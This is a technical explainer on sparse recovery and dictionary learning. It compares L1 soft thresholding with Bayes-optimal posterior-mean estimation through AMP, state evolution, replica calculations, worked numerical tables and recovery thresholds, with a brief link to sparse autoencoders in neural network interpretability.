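# Bayes-optimal and L1-penalized estimators in sparse recovery and dictionary learning

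## The sparse recovery problem and the tools used to analyse it

Sparse recovery is the problem of reconstructing a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of linear measurements. Engineers call it compressed sensing, and it arises in image processing, astronomy and systems biology. Because there are fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many lists fit the measurements, but knowing that most of the entries are zero is often enough to identify the right one.

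The standard way to use that knowledge, which Candès, Tao and Donoho made popular in the mid-2000s, is to choose the solution with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The Bayes-optimal alternative starts from the probability distribution that produced the signal and averages over every signal compatible with the data. It is more accurate by construction, but it needs information that the L1 method does not. Theorists know the size of the difference in accuracy in great detail for some versions of the problem and hardly at all for others.

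### The model

The measurements follow the equation

    y = D x + w

Here y is a vector of M measurements and x is the sparse code, a vector of N coefficients that are mostly zero. D is an M by N matrix called the dictionary (the compressed sensing literature says "measurement matrix"), and w is Gaussian noise with variance Delta in each entry. The measurement ratio alpha = M/N and the density rho, the fraction of coefficients that are nonzero, describe how difficult the problem is.

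Most of the theory uses a Bernoulli–Gaussian prior for x, in which each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − rho and otherwise comes from a Gaussian, taken here to have mean zero and variance one. The running example has N = 1,000, M = 500 and rho = 0.1, so alpha = 0.5 and about 100 of the 1,000 coefficients are nonzero, in unknown positions.

Five hundred equations are enough to determine a sufficiently sparse code. Suppose two different codes, each with at most m nonzero entries, gave the same y. Their difference would have at most 2m nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero, so some 2m columns of D would be linearly dependent. The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, so if it exceeds 2m, no two such codes can give the same y. A random Gaussian D with 500 rows has spark 501, which makes codes with up to 250 nonzero entries unique in this sense. This result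 doesn't provide a way to find the code.

*Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) takes the entries of D to be independent with mean zero and variance 1/N, so each column has squared length close to alpha. Its equations depend on no other property of the entries, which may be Gaussian or plus-or-minus a constant. Theorists then let N grow without bound while alpha and rho stay fixed. In that limit random fluctuations average out, and an estimator's error becomes a fixed number that one can calculate.

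### When the dictionary is unknown too

In the learning version nobody hands over D. The data are P vectors, stacked as the columns of a matrix Y, with

    Y = D X

plus noise if there is any. Each column of X is a separate sparse code. The sample ratio gamma = P/N counts observed vectors per dictionary column. With P = 5,000 in the running example, gamma is 5 and Y holds 2.5 million numbers. The unknowns are 500,000 dictionary entries and roughly 500,000 nonzero coefficients, plus the positions of those coefficients among five million places.

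Y never determines D and X uniquely. Swapping two columns of D along with the matching rows of X leaves Y unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of a column and its row. Recovery therefore always means recovery up to these changes, with the columns of D scaled to a fixed length. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a worse ambiguity, in which many quite different pairs of D and X can reproduce the same Y when D has more columns than rows, and only strong structural assumptions single out the true pair.

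People outside signal processing now care about the problem because of this version. Researchers who want to understand a neural network record its internal activations, which are long vectors of numbers, and assume that each vector is a sum of a few "features" from a much larger set. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Bricken and colleagues explicitly framed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as dictionary learning on such activations. An SAE is a one-hidden-layer network that rebuilds its input from a few active hidden units. Its output weights correspond to D and its hidden units to x. A common version, used in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), is trained with an L1 penalty on the hidden units.

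Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match the classical sparse recovery setup only approximately. SAE codes are usually nonnegative, whereas Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients take both signs. An SAE also computes its code in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, while classical methods solve an optimization problem for every vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats SAEs as statistical estimators for the dictionary learning problem and examines when they give consistent answers. Often they do not, and two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries and codes. The paper also proves that a perfectly stable dictionary need not give stable codes.

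The choice of estimator matters in practice because if an L1-trained network misses features that a better estimator could have found in the same activations, the people reading its output miss them too. With any estimator, a good fit does not show that the dictionary is the right one, since an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the real features of the network being studied violate the model's assumptions, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

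### Two families of estimator

Penalized least squares picks the code that minimizes

    (1/2) ||y − D x||² + lambda × [pen(x_1) + ... + pen(x_N)]

where the squared term measures misfit, pen is a penalty on each coefficient and lambda sets the exchange rate between them. Taking pen(x) = |x| gives the LASSO, and letting lambda shrink to zero gives L1 minimization. Taking pen(x) = 1 for every nonzero x gives the L0 penalty, which simply counts. Counting is the more faithful expression of sparsity, but the resulting problem is NP-hard. The L1 objective is convex, so it has no false minima, and in the noiseless case standard linear programming software solves it. Various nonconvex penalties lie in between. All of these methods work without a model of the nonzero coefficients, and in the noiseless problem the success of L1 minimization does not depend on how those coefficients are distributed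 at all.

The posterior mean takes a different route. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the Gaussian noise to give a probability for every candidate code:

    p(x | y) = (1/Z) × prior(x) × exp( −||y − D x||² / (2 Delta) )

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It looks like bookkeeping, but the replica calculation below is entirely about it. The posterior mean m_i is the average of x_i under this distribution, and it has the smallest possible mean squared error. The proof takes two lines. For any guess a, which may depend on y in any way,

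    Avg[(x_i − a)² | y] = Avg[(x_i − m_i)² | y] + (m_i − a)²

because the cross term contains Avg[x_i − m_i | y], which is zero. The right-hand side is smallest at a = m_i, for every y, so no function of the data does better on average.

That argument holds only for squared error; under absolute error, the best estimate is the posterior median. The MAP estimate, the single most probable code, minimizes neither error. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, observe that MAP and the posterior mean barely differ when observations far outnumber unknowns, since the posterior then concentrates around one point. When the two are comparable in number, as they are here, they expect the MAP estimate to overfit badly.

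The Bayes-optimal estimator is guaranteed to be optimal only if the prior and the noise level in its formula are the true ones. It is also hard to compute exactly, because the average has to run over every possible set of nonzero positions. In the running example, there are more than 10^139 ways to place 100 nonzeros among 1,000 positions.

### Decoupling: one coefficient at a time

What rescues the calculation is that a large random problem falls apart into N small ones. Suppose that some procedure has produced an estimate a of the code, with mean squared error E per coefficient. To refine coefficient i, take the residual y − D a, project it onto column i, divide by alpha (the squared length of the column) and add the old estimate back:

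    r_i = a_i + (1/alpha) × sum over k of D_ki (y − D a)_k

Substituting y = D x + w and using the column length gives

    r_i = x_i + (1/alpha) × sum over k of D_ki [ w_k + sum over j ≠ i of D_kj (x_j − a_j) ]

The first term is the true coefficient, and the rest is interference from measurement noise and errors in the other 999 coefficients. The square bracket has variance Delta + E, since it adds N small terms, each with a factor of variance 1/N. Multiplying by D_ki and summing over the M measurements gives a variance of alpha (Delta + E), and dividing by alpha² leaves (Delta + E)/alpha. The interference is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms.

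So coefficient i behaves as if someone had measured it alone, through Gaussian noise of variance

    v = (Delta + E) / alpha

The problem now depends on the dictionary only through alpha. Uncertainty about the other coefficients acts as additional noise, and having few measurements amplifies it. The remaining task is to estimate one number from one noisy reading, and a function eta that does this is called a denoiser. For the L1 penalty, the denoiser is soft thresholding, which sets small readings to zero and shrinks the rest by a fixed amount. For the Bayes-optimal estimator, it is the posterior mean of a single coefficient.

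### Approximate message passing and state evolution

Repeating the refinement gives an algorithm, with one catch. After the first pass the estimate a depends on D, so the errors x_j − a_j are no longer independent of the entries D_kj that multiply them, and the Gaussian argument breaks down. Approximate message passing (AMP) repairs it with a correction term. Starting from a_0 = 0 and z_0 = y, it repeats

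    r_t     = a_t + (1/alpha) Dᵀ z_t
    a_{t+1} = eta(r_t ; v_t)
    z_{t+1} = y − D a_{t+1} + (1/alpha) b_t z_t

where b_t is the average slope of eta over the entries of r_t. The last term of the third line is the correction, which physicists call the Onsager term; its ancestor is the 1977 work of Thouless, Anderson and Palmer on magnetic materials. Each pass costs two multiplications by the dictionary. In the experiments of Krzakala and colleagues the number of passes needed hardly changed with N.

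AMP can be used for both estimators, depending on the choice of eta. If eta is soft thresholding with threshold theta, any fixed point of the iteration satisfies the optimality condition of the LASSO with lambda = theta × (alpha − b). If eta is the posterior mean under the true prior, AMP is meant to compute the Bayes-optimal estimate.

Because every pass reduces to the scalar problem, one number is enough to follow the algorithm. State evolution is the recursion

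    v_t     = (Delta + E_t) / alpha
    E_{t+1} = Avg[ ( eta(X + sqrt(v_t) G ; v_t) − X )² ]

with X a coefficient drawn from the true prior and G a standard Gaussian. It starts at E_0 = rho, the error of guessing zero everywhere. For the running example without measurement noise, and with the Bayes-optimal denoiser, numerical integration gives:

| Pass t | Error E_t | Effective noise v_t |
|---|---|---|
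| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

A smaller error reduces the interference, which improves the estimate on the next pass, so the error falls to zero. But Krzakala and colleagues found that below a critical alpha the recursion has another fixed point, at a positive error, where AMP stops. Much of the difference between the estimators comes from where such fixed points appear for each denoiser.

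Barbier, Macris and colleagues (2017) report in *Mutual Information and Optimality of Approximate Message-Passing in Random Linear Estimation* that state evolution has been proved for scalar coefficients and random Gaussian dictionaries. It is exact only in the limit of large N, so at N = 1,000 individual runs scatter around the figures in the table.

### The replica method

State evolution describes one algorithm. To learn what the best conceivable estimator achieves, with unlimited computing power, theorists turn to the normalizing constant Z.

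Z depends on the random D and y and is exponentially large or small in N, so a few rare instances can dominate its average. But log Z divided by N converges to a typical value, called the free entropy, as N grows. The mutual information per coefficient between signal and measurements equals minus the average of log Z divided by N, up to a known constant, and one can derive the smallest achievable error from this mutual information.

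Averaging a logarithm directly is intractable, so the replica method, which physicists invented for disordered magnets, goes around it:

    Avg[log Z] = limit, as n → 0, of (Avg[Z^n] − 1) / n

For a positive integer n, Z^n is the normalizing constant of n independent copies ("replicas") of the unknown code, all with the same D and y. Averaging over D and the noise is then an ordinary Gaussian integral. After this averaging, the copies interact only through their overlaps, which are the averages over i of x_i x'_i, where x and x' are two copies or a copy and the true signal. When N is large, the integral over the overlaps concentrates at its extreme point. The last step takes the formula derived for positive integers n and lets n go to zero.

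In the Bayes-optimal case all of this boils down to a function of one variable, the error E. In terms of mutual information per coefficient it reads

    i(E) = I(v) + (alpha/2) × [ ln(1 + E/Delta) − E/(Delta + E) ],   v = (Delta + E)/alpha

where I(v) is the mutual information between a single coefficient and a reading of it through noise of variance v. The replica prediction is that the true mutual information is the minimum of i(E), which is the same as the maximum of the free entropy, and that the E at the minimum is the smallest achievable error.

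The derivative of i(E) is alpha (E − mmse(v)) / (2 (Delta + E)²), where mmse(v) is the posterior-mean error on one coefficient at noise v. It is zero exactly when E = mmse(v), which is the fixed-point condition of state evolution. The fixed points of AMP are therefore the stationary points of the replica formula. AMP starts at E = rho and converges to the largest fixed point, while the Bayes-optimal error is the fixed point with the lowest i(E). Often there is only one fixed point, and AMP is then optimal. The problem is in the hard region when AMP converges to a fixed point other than the Bayes-optimal one.

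### Replica symmetry and what has a proof

The derivation relies on a guess called replica symmetry, which is that all copies are equivalent, so any two of them have the same overlap. Barbier (2019), in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*, describes this in terms of samples, whose overlap concentrates on a single value when the system is large. The assumption is false for magnets at low temperature and for many combinatorial optimization problems, where the posterior breaks into many distant clusters and the correct formulas are far more complicated.

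The guess is safe when the assumed prior and noise level are correct. If a signal is drawn from the prior and data are then generated from it, the signal is a sample from the posterior given the data, so replacing it with a fresh posterior sample leaves any average unchanged. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity. It implies that the overlap between two posterior samples equals, on average, the overlap between a sample and the true signal. It also implies that the posterior variance AMP computes matches its actual squared error, so one number describes both, whereas a wrong prior would require two. Barbier uses the identity to prove that the overlap concentrates at every noise level and sample size. His proof applies to bounded signals and requires a vanishing amount of side information, which does not alter the limiting free entropy. Barbier and Panchenko (2020), in *Strong replica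 symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference*, extend the result from pairs to overlaps among any number of samples, provided that the free energy (the free entropy with its sign reversed) concentrates.

This argument does not cover penalized estimators, because they are not posterior means under the true prior. The L1 penalty is convex, so it does not produce separate clusters of competing minima. Nonconvex penalties can have such clusters, so a replica prediction about them needs a separate check of whether the replica-symmetric solution is stable.

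Even with safe overlaps, the replica method is not a proof, because the exchange of limits and the passage to n = 0 lack justification. For a known Gaussian dictionary, mathematicians have confirmed the answer by other means. In *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact*, Reeves and Pfister (2016) proved the formulas for the mutual information and the smallest error, a problem they describe as open for over a decade. Their proof derives the decoupling relation E ≈ mmse(v) directly, with an error bound that shrinks as a power of N. It assumes that the coefficients are independent with a bounded fourth moment. It also requires the "single-crossing" property, which is roughly that the predicted error curve crosses the curve of stationary points at most once. The Bernoulli–Gaussian prior has a bounded fourth moment, and one can check the crossing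 condition numerically for each rho.

Barbier and colleagues derived the same formula by a different method, for coefficients that take finitely many values. This excludes the Bernoulli–Gaussian prior, although they expect their method to extend to mixed priors with more technical work. They also proved that AMP attains the smallest possible error everywhere outside the hard region. Inside it, they know of no polynomial-time local algorithm that does, and researchers in the field conjecture that none exists. In *The Mutual Information in Random Linear Estimation Beyond i.i.d. Matrices*, Barbier and Macris (2018) later extended the mutual-information formula to a large class of rotationally invariant matrices, whose entries can be correlated.

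All of these theorems about the linear model take D as known and random, and N as infinite.

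## Estimating one noisy number: soft thresholding against the posterior mean

Decoupling leaves a single coefficient x to estimate from a single reading,

    r = x + sqrt(v) G

where G is a standard Gaussian and v is the noise variance. Nothing here needs a large system, so the comparison between the L1 penalty and the Bayes-optimal estimate comes down to a few lines of calculus. Throughout, x follows the Bernoulli–Gaussian prior.

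### The soft threshold

With one reading, the LASSO chooses the x that minimizes

    (1/2) (r − x)² + theta |x|

Suppose the minimum lies at a positive x. The derivative there is x − r + theta, and setting it to zero gives x = r − theta, which is positive only if r exceeds theta. By symmetry, a negative minimum is x = r + theta and requires r below −theta. For any reading between −theta and theta, the objective rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at zero itself. The solution is

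    soft(r; theta) = sign(r) × max(|r| − theta, 0)

For a single number the threshold equals the penalty weight lambda, without the factor alpha − b that separates them in AMP.

The slope of theta |x| is the same at x = 0.1 as at x = 100. The penalty therefore sets readings smaller than theta in magnitude to zero and moves all larger ones toward zero by theta, even when there is strong evidence that the coefficient is nonzero. This is the shrinkage bias of the L1 penalty, and SAEs trained with that penalty have the same bias.

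### The posterior mean

If x is zero, r is Gaussian with variance v. If x is nonzero, r is the sum of two independent Gaussians and has variance 1 + v. Bayes' rule compares the two densities at the observed r and weights them by the prior, which gives the odds that x is nonzero:

    odds(r) = [rho/(1 − rho)] × sqrt(v/(1 + v)) × exp( r² / (2v(1 + v)) )

The corresponding probability is pi(r) = odds(r)/(1 + odds(r)). Statisticians call it the posterior inclusion probability.

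Given that x is nonzero, the problem is the textbook one of a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise, where the posterior of x is Gaussian with mean r/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v). Averaging over the two cases, with zero contributing nothing, leaves

    m(r) = pi(r) × r/(1 + v)

So the posterior mean is the probability that x is nonzero times the Gaussian shrinkage of r. *On MMSE and MAP Denoising Under Sparse Representation Modeling* (Turek, Yavneh and colleagues, 2010) derives this formula for signals of any variance. It uses square dictionaries with orthonormal columns, for which the full problem splits exactly into scalar ones for any N.

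There is a second way to write the same estimate. If p(r) is the overall density of the readings, then

    m(r) = r + v × d/dr ln p(r)

*Trainable ISTA for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2018) uses this version to build the denoising step of a recovery algorithm. This version also makes the shape of the curve easy to see. Near zero, most readings come from zero coefficients, so ln p(r) has slope close to −r/v and the correction nearly cancels r. Far from zero, nearly all readings come from nonzero coefficients, so the slope is −r/(1 + v) and the estimate is r/(1 + v). Other sparse priors give similar curves. *Resolution-Adaptive Compact-Support Priors for Bayesian Wavelet Denoising* (2026) plots them for a prior whose nonzero part has a bounded range. These curves stay near zero for small readings and climb toward the diagonal for larger ones, but never leave that range.

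### A worked example

This example uses rho = 0.1, a noise standard deviation of 0.2 (so v = 0.04), and a soft threshold of 0.3, which is 1.5 noise standard deviations. The odds formula becomes 0.0218 × exp(12.02 r²).

| Reading r | Probability x is nonzero | r/1.04 | Posterior mean | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.192 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.481 | 0.147 | 0.2 |
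| 1.0 | 0.9997 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.0000 | 1.923 | 1.923 | 1.7 |

At r = 1.0 the coefficient is almost certainly nonzero, but soft thresholding still subtracts 0.3 from the reading, giving 0.7, while the posterior mean subtracts only 0.04. Given this reading, the true x has mean 0.961 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.039. Soft thresholding has an expected squared error of 0.107, which is larger by the square of the gap between the two estimates.

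At large readings, the Gaussian shrinkage in the posterior mean is proportional to r, so the usual description "nearly unbiased" isn't quite exact. A reading of 8 would shrink by 0.31, slightly more than under soft thresholding. Coefficients of that size practically never occur under a unit-variance prior. They could occur if the assumed variance were too small, and the estimate would then be worse than the formula predicts.

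A reading of r = 0.5 lies 2.5 noise standard deviations from zero, yet the probability that x is nonzero is only 0.305, because zeros outnumber nonzeros nine to one and readings from nonzero coefficients are spread over a wide range. So x is either exactly zero or somewhere around 0.48. The posterior mean of 0.147 is a poor guess in both cases, but it has the smallest expected squared error. The posterior mean has a slope of about 1.5 at r = 0.5, whereas soft thresholding has slope zero below the threshold and one above it.

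Turek and colleagues split the error of the posterior mean into the error that would remain if we knew which coefficients are nonzero and the extra error from not knowing. For a single reading r, the ratio of the second part to the first is (r²/(v(1 + v))) × (1 − pi(r)). In the example, this ratio peaks at about 4.2, at a reading of 0.51. It falls toward zero for very small readings, where the estimate would be close to zero even if the coefficient were nonzero, and for very large ones, where the coefficient is almost certainly nonzero.

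The posterior mean has an average squared error of 0.0080 per coefficient under the prior, by numerical integration, and 0.0038 of this would remain if the support were known. Soft thresholding at 0.3 has an error of 0.0114. That threshold is slightly too high, but the best one, about 0.25, only lowers the error to 0.0109, which is about 36 percent above the posterior mean's optimal 0.0080. Roughly 86 percent of the error at threshold 0.3 comes from the nonzero coefficients, which are one in ten.

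The relative gap depends on the noise. As v shrinks, every nonzero coefficient becomes large compared with the noise, and uncertainty about the support adds less and less to the posterior mean's error, which approaches rho × v, or 0.1 v here. The error of the best soft threshold approaches 0.329 v, for reasons given in the worst-case calculation below.

The gap also depends on what the nonzero values look like. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (Montanari, 2010) compares the two rules on a prior where x is +1 or −1 with probability 0.05 each and zero otherwise. The noise standard deviation is 0.3, and the soft threshold is 1.1402 noise standard deviations, or 0.342. At a reading of 2, soft thresholding returns 1.66, although x cannot exceed 1, while the posterior mean returns 1.00. Soft thresholding can therefore shrink too little as well as too much, because it does not take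 into account which values x can take.

### The worst case for soft thresholding

One advantage is that we can bound the error of soft thresholding for every sparse signal at once. We measure everything in units of the noise standard deviation, so that v = 1, and write tau for the threshold in those units. Let R(x) be the expected squared error when the true coefficient is x.

When x = 0, the estimate is nonzero only if the noise exceeds tau in size, and then it equals the excess. Hence

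    R(0) = 2 × integral from tau to infinity of (g − tau)² phi(g) dg
         = 2 [ (1 + tau²) Phi(−tau) − tau phi(tau) ]

with phi the standard normal density and Phi its distribution function. When x is very large, the reading always clears the threshold, the estimate is x + G − tau, and the error is G − tau. Its mean square is 1 + tau², one unit for the noise and tau² for the bias.

Between these extremes the risk only goes up. To see why, differentiate the squared error with respect to x. Above the threshold the estimate moves one for one with x, so the error does not change. Below it the estimate stays at zero and the error is the whole of x. What is left is

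    dR/dx = 2x × Probability( |x + G| ≤ tau )

which is positive for every positive x. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) states this monotonicity as a lemma. It follows that very large nonzero values are the worst case. They suffer the full bias, and nothing offsets it, whereas a moderate coefficient sometimes falls below the threshold and a zero estimate costs only x². If there is a limit on the size of the signal, the worst case puts every nonzero entry at the largest size the limit permits, according to *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics* (2022).

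A signal of density rho therefore has, at worst, the error

    M(rho, tau) = rho (1 + tau²) + 2 (1 − rho) [ (1 + tau²) Phi(−tau) − tau phi(tau) ]

per coefficient, in units of the noise variance. Raising tau reduces the second term and increases the first. For rho = 0.1:

| Threshold tau | Error from zeros | Error from nonzeros | Total M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.125 | 0.502 |
| 1.0 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 0.336 |
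| 1.14 | 0.099 | 0.230 | 0.329 |
| 1.5 | 0.041 | 0.325 | 0.366 |
| 2.0 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

Setting the derivative with respect to tau to zero gives the condition

    rho tau = 2 (1 − rho) [ phi(tau) − tau Phi(−tau) ]

and at rho = 0.1 its solution is Montanari's 1.1402, with M = 0.3288. So even a signal that an adversary designs cannot push the error above about a third of the noise variance. The same number turns out to be the measurement ratio that L1 minimization needs at this density, a link that *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) first drew.

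Only nonzero values at infinity reach the bound exactly, but much smaller values come close. In *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010) asked how small the nonzero values can be while still producing 98 percent of the worst-case error. For rho = 0.1, the formulas above give about 3.1 noise standard deviations. In the worked example that is 0.62, and more than half of the nonzero coefficients are larger. The error is close to the worst case whenever the nonzero values are well above the noise, which is why the error of the best soft threshold tends to 0.329 v as the noise becomes small.

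Much of the gap to the posterior mean reflects information and not the shape of the soft-thresholding curve. Suppose the density is known but the distribution of the nonzero values is not. Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), in *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, computed the worst-case error of several rules under these terms, each with its best tuning:

| Rule | Density 0.01 | Density 0.1 | Density 0.25 |
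|---|---|---|---|
| Hard thresholding (keep r unchanged above the threshold) | 0.0729 | 0.4497 | 0.8141 |
| Soft thresholding | 0.0612 | 0.3288 | 0.5829 |
| Firm thresholding | 0.0552 | 0.3165 | 0.5763 |
| Best possible rule | 0.0533 | 0.3025 | 0.5516 |

Firm thresholding sets readings below one threshold to zero, leaves readings above a second threshold unchanged and interpolates between them. This removes the bias on large values but improves only slightly on soft thresholding. Hard thresholding also removes the bias but does much worse, because moderate coefficients near the threshold cause large errors. The best possible rule is the posterior mean for the least favorable sparse prior. At density 0.1, the error of soft thresholding is only about 9 percent higher than the error of that rule.

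Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari also note that the ratio between soft thresholding and the best rule tends to one as the density goes to zero, but the convergence is slow. In their table, the excess is about 6 percent at density 0.25, 9 percent at 0.1 and 15 percent at 0.01, so it is still growing at the sparsest level. The limit is therefore a poor guide to densities that occur in practice.

### Squared error or the right support

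So far the criterion has been squared error, but people often want to know which coefficients are nonzero. The posterior mean doesn't identify them. pi(r) is positive at every reading, so m(r) is zero only if r is exactly zero. Applied to 1,000 readings, the rule returns 1,000 nonzero numbers, most of them tiny.

A test for whether x is nonzero should threshold the posterior inclusion probability pi(r). Declaring x nonzero when pi(r) exceeds one half minimizes the expected number of errors. Lower cutoffs give more detections but also more false alarms, and Reeves and Pfister (2019) note in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* that the distribution of pi(r) determines the best achievable tradeoff between detections and false alarms.

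A MAP estimate looks like a natural alternative, but it needs care with this prior. Zero has positive probability while every individual nonzero value has none, so the single most probable value is always zero. Turek and colleagues avoid this by maximizing the probability of the support and then applying the Gaussian shrinkage to the coefficients they keep. For one coefficient, their rule keeps r when

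    r² > 2v(1 + v) × ln[ ((1 − rho)/rho) × sqrt((1 + v)/v) ]

which is the condition pi(r) > 1/2 in another form. In the worked example, the cutoff is 0.564, or 2.8 noise standard deviations.

Since pi(r) increases with |r|, thresholding the probability amounts to thresholding |r|. Soft thresholding with theta = 0.564 therefore selects exactly the same coefficients as the optimal rule. Its difficulty is that a single number fixes both which readings survive and how much the survivors lose. For 1,000 coefficients, 100 of them nonzero, the averages are:

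| Rule | Squared error per coefficient | Nonzeros missed (of 100) | Zeros kept (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.0080 | 0 | 900 |
| Keep if pi(r) > 1/2, then r/1.04 | 0.0094 | 42 | 4 |
| Soft thresholding, theta = 0.25 | 0.0109 | 19 | 190 |
| Soft thresholding, theta = 0.30 | 0.0114 | 23 | 120 |
| Soft thresholding, theta = 0.564 | 0.0234 | 42 | 4 |

The soft threshold that is best for squared error keeps more than twice as many zeros as true nonzeros. The soft threshold that is best for recovering the support has nearly three times the optimal squared error. Dropping the subtraction once the support is chosen removes most of that excess error and gives a lower squared error than any soft threshold (second row).

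No rule does well at finding the support here because the prior draws the nonzero coefficients from a Gaussian, which puts many of them close to zero. About 16 percent are within one noise standard deviation of zero, and no function of r can reliably tell those from true zeros. Most of the 42 misses would disappear if the nonzero values were all well away from zero.

Selection always increases squared error because it moves the estimate away from m(r). Setting a coefficient to zero adds m(r)², and keeping it at r/(1 + v) adds the square of (1 − pi(r)) × r/(1 + v). In the example, the total increase is 16 percent.

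Minimizing expected absolute error instead of squared error gives the posterior median, which can be exactly zero and has little bias. *Needles and straw in haystacks* (Johnstone and Silverman, 2004) uses it for priors that mix a point mass at zero with a heavy-tailed density. The median is exactly zero when positive values and negative values each have less than half of the posterior probability, so it acts as a threshold. In the worked example, it becomes nonzero at a reading just above 0.564, and at r = 1.0 it is 0.961, the same as the mean to three decimals.

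Reeves and Pfister tested how closely detection in the linear problem matches the scalar case. They drew 10,000 coefficients with density 0.2 and used AMP to approximate the inclusion probabilities. When the squared errors matched, the tradeoff between true and false detections looked much the same as for separate readings. But setting coefficients to zero during AMP would raise the noise of the next pass, so selection should come after the last pass.

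## Exact recovery with a known dictionary: the region that L1 minimization loses

Without measurement noise, an estimator can recover the sparse code exactly, so the relevant difference between L1 minimization and Bayes-optimal estimation is how many measurements each needs. For a random Gaussian dictionary, each method has a critical measurement ratio at each density rho. As N grows, the method's probability of exact recovery tends to one above that ratio and to zero below it.

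Three of these critical ratios are of interest here. The information-theoretic threshold applies to any method, however slow. The AMP threshold, alpha_AMP, applies to AMP with the posterior mean as its denoiser, and the Donoho–Tanner threshold, alpha_L1, applies to L1 minimization. For a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal they are:

| Density rho | Information-theoretic threshold | AMP threshold | Donoho–Tanner threshold |
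|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.208 | 0.329 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.355 | 0.511 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.589 | 0.750 |

Krzakala and colleagues report 0.40, about 0.59 and about 0.75 for the last row. The L1 values in the other rows come from the table of soft-thresholding risks in Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013), and the other AMP values come from solving the state evolution equations numerically.

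The running example has 100 nonzero coefficients among 1,000. To recover them, L1 minimization needs about 329 measurements, AMP needs about 208, and an exhaustive search would need 101. All three succeed with M = 500 measurements. At that M, L1 minimization can recover up to about 193 nonzeros, AMP up to about 317, and an exhaustive search, in principle, up to 499.

L1 minimization is least efficient relative to AMP when signals are very sparse. At density 0.01, it uses about six measurements per nonzero coefficient, while AMP uses about 3.1. At density 0.4, L1 minimization uses fewer than two and AMP uses about 1.5.

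### Why one measurement more than the number of nonzeros is enough

The spark argument showed that 500 random measurements determine every code with up to 250 nonzero entries. This holds even for codes that an adversary picks after seeing D. If the nonzero values come from a continuous distribution, the limit nearly doubles.

Suppose the true code has K nonzeros, with K smaller than M, and consider a set of fewer than M positions that omits at least one of the true ones. A code supported on this set can reproduce y only if y lies in the span of the corresponding columns of D. An omitted column is not in that span, because any M columns of a Gaussian D are linearly independent. So y lies in the span only if the true nonzero values satisfy a particular linear equation, which has probability zero when the values come from a continuous distribution. Since there are finitely many such sets, the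 true code is the only solution with fewer than M nonzeros, with probability one. If M is smaller than K, there are K unknowns and only M equations even when the positions are known.

The posterior distribution gives the same solution without an explicit search. Krzakala and colleagues show this by counting spikes. As the noise goes to zero, each measurement confines the code to an infinitely thin slice of space, which contributes a spike (a Dirac delta function) to the posterior. Each zero coefficient contributes another, because the prior gives zero a positive probability. Near the true code there are therefore alpha N + (1 − rho) N spikes. Integrating over the N coefficients removes N of them and leaves (alpha − rho) N, so the probability near the true code diverges if alpha exceeds rho. Every other solution has fewer zeros, so its share of the probability vanishes. The argument holds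 for any distribution of nonzero values, provided that the prior allows all the values that occur.

Wu and Verdú (2012), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, put this limit into a more general form. Their setting is a signal with independent coefficients from a known distribution, and their answer uses a quantity that Alfréd Rényi defined in 1959, the information dimension:

    d(X) = limit, as m → infinity, of H(floor(m X)) / log m

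Here floor(m X) is X rounded down to a grid of spacing 1/m, and H is the Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the result. The information dimension measures how fast this number grows as the grid becomes finer. An ordinary continuous variable needs one more bit each time the spacing halves, so its dimension is 1. For a variable with finitely many values, the number of bits stops growing once the grid separates those values, so its dimension is 0.

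The information dimension of a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient lies between that of a discrete variable and that of a continuous one. At density 0.1, recording whether the coefficient is zero takes 0.469 bits, regardless of precision. Recording its value to L binary places takes about L + 2.05 more bits, but only in the 10 percent of cases where it is nonzero. The average total is about 0.469 + 0.1 × (L + 2.05) bits. Dividing by L gives 0.167 at 10 binary places, 0.134 at 20 and 0.107 at 100, and the limit is 0.1. In general, the information dimension of a mixture of a discrete and a continuous part is the weight of the continuous part, which is rho for a sparse signal.

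Wu and Verdú prove that the information dimension is the smallest measurement ratio that allows recovery with vanishing error probability, even if the measurements must be linear and the reconstruction must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in y changes the reconstruction by at most a fixed multiple of that change. For discrete-continuous mixtures, this multiple need not grow with N; it depends on how far alpha is above the limit. They also show that random Gaussian matrices have the same threshold as the best nonlinear measurements. L1 minimization therefore fails between rho and alpha_L1 even though the measurements contain enough information for recovery.

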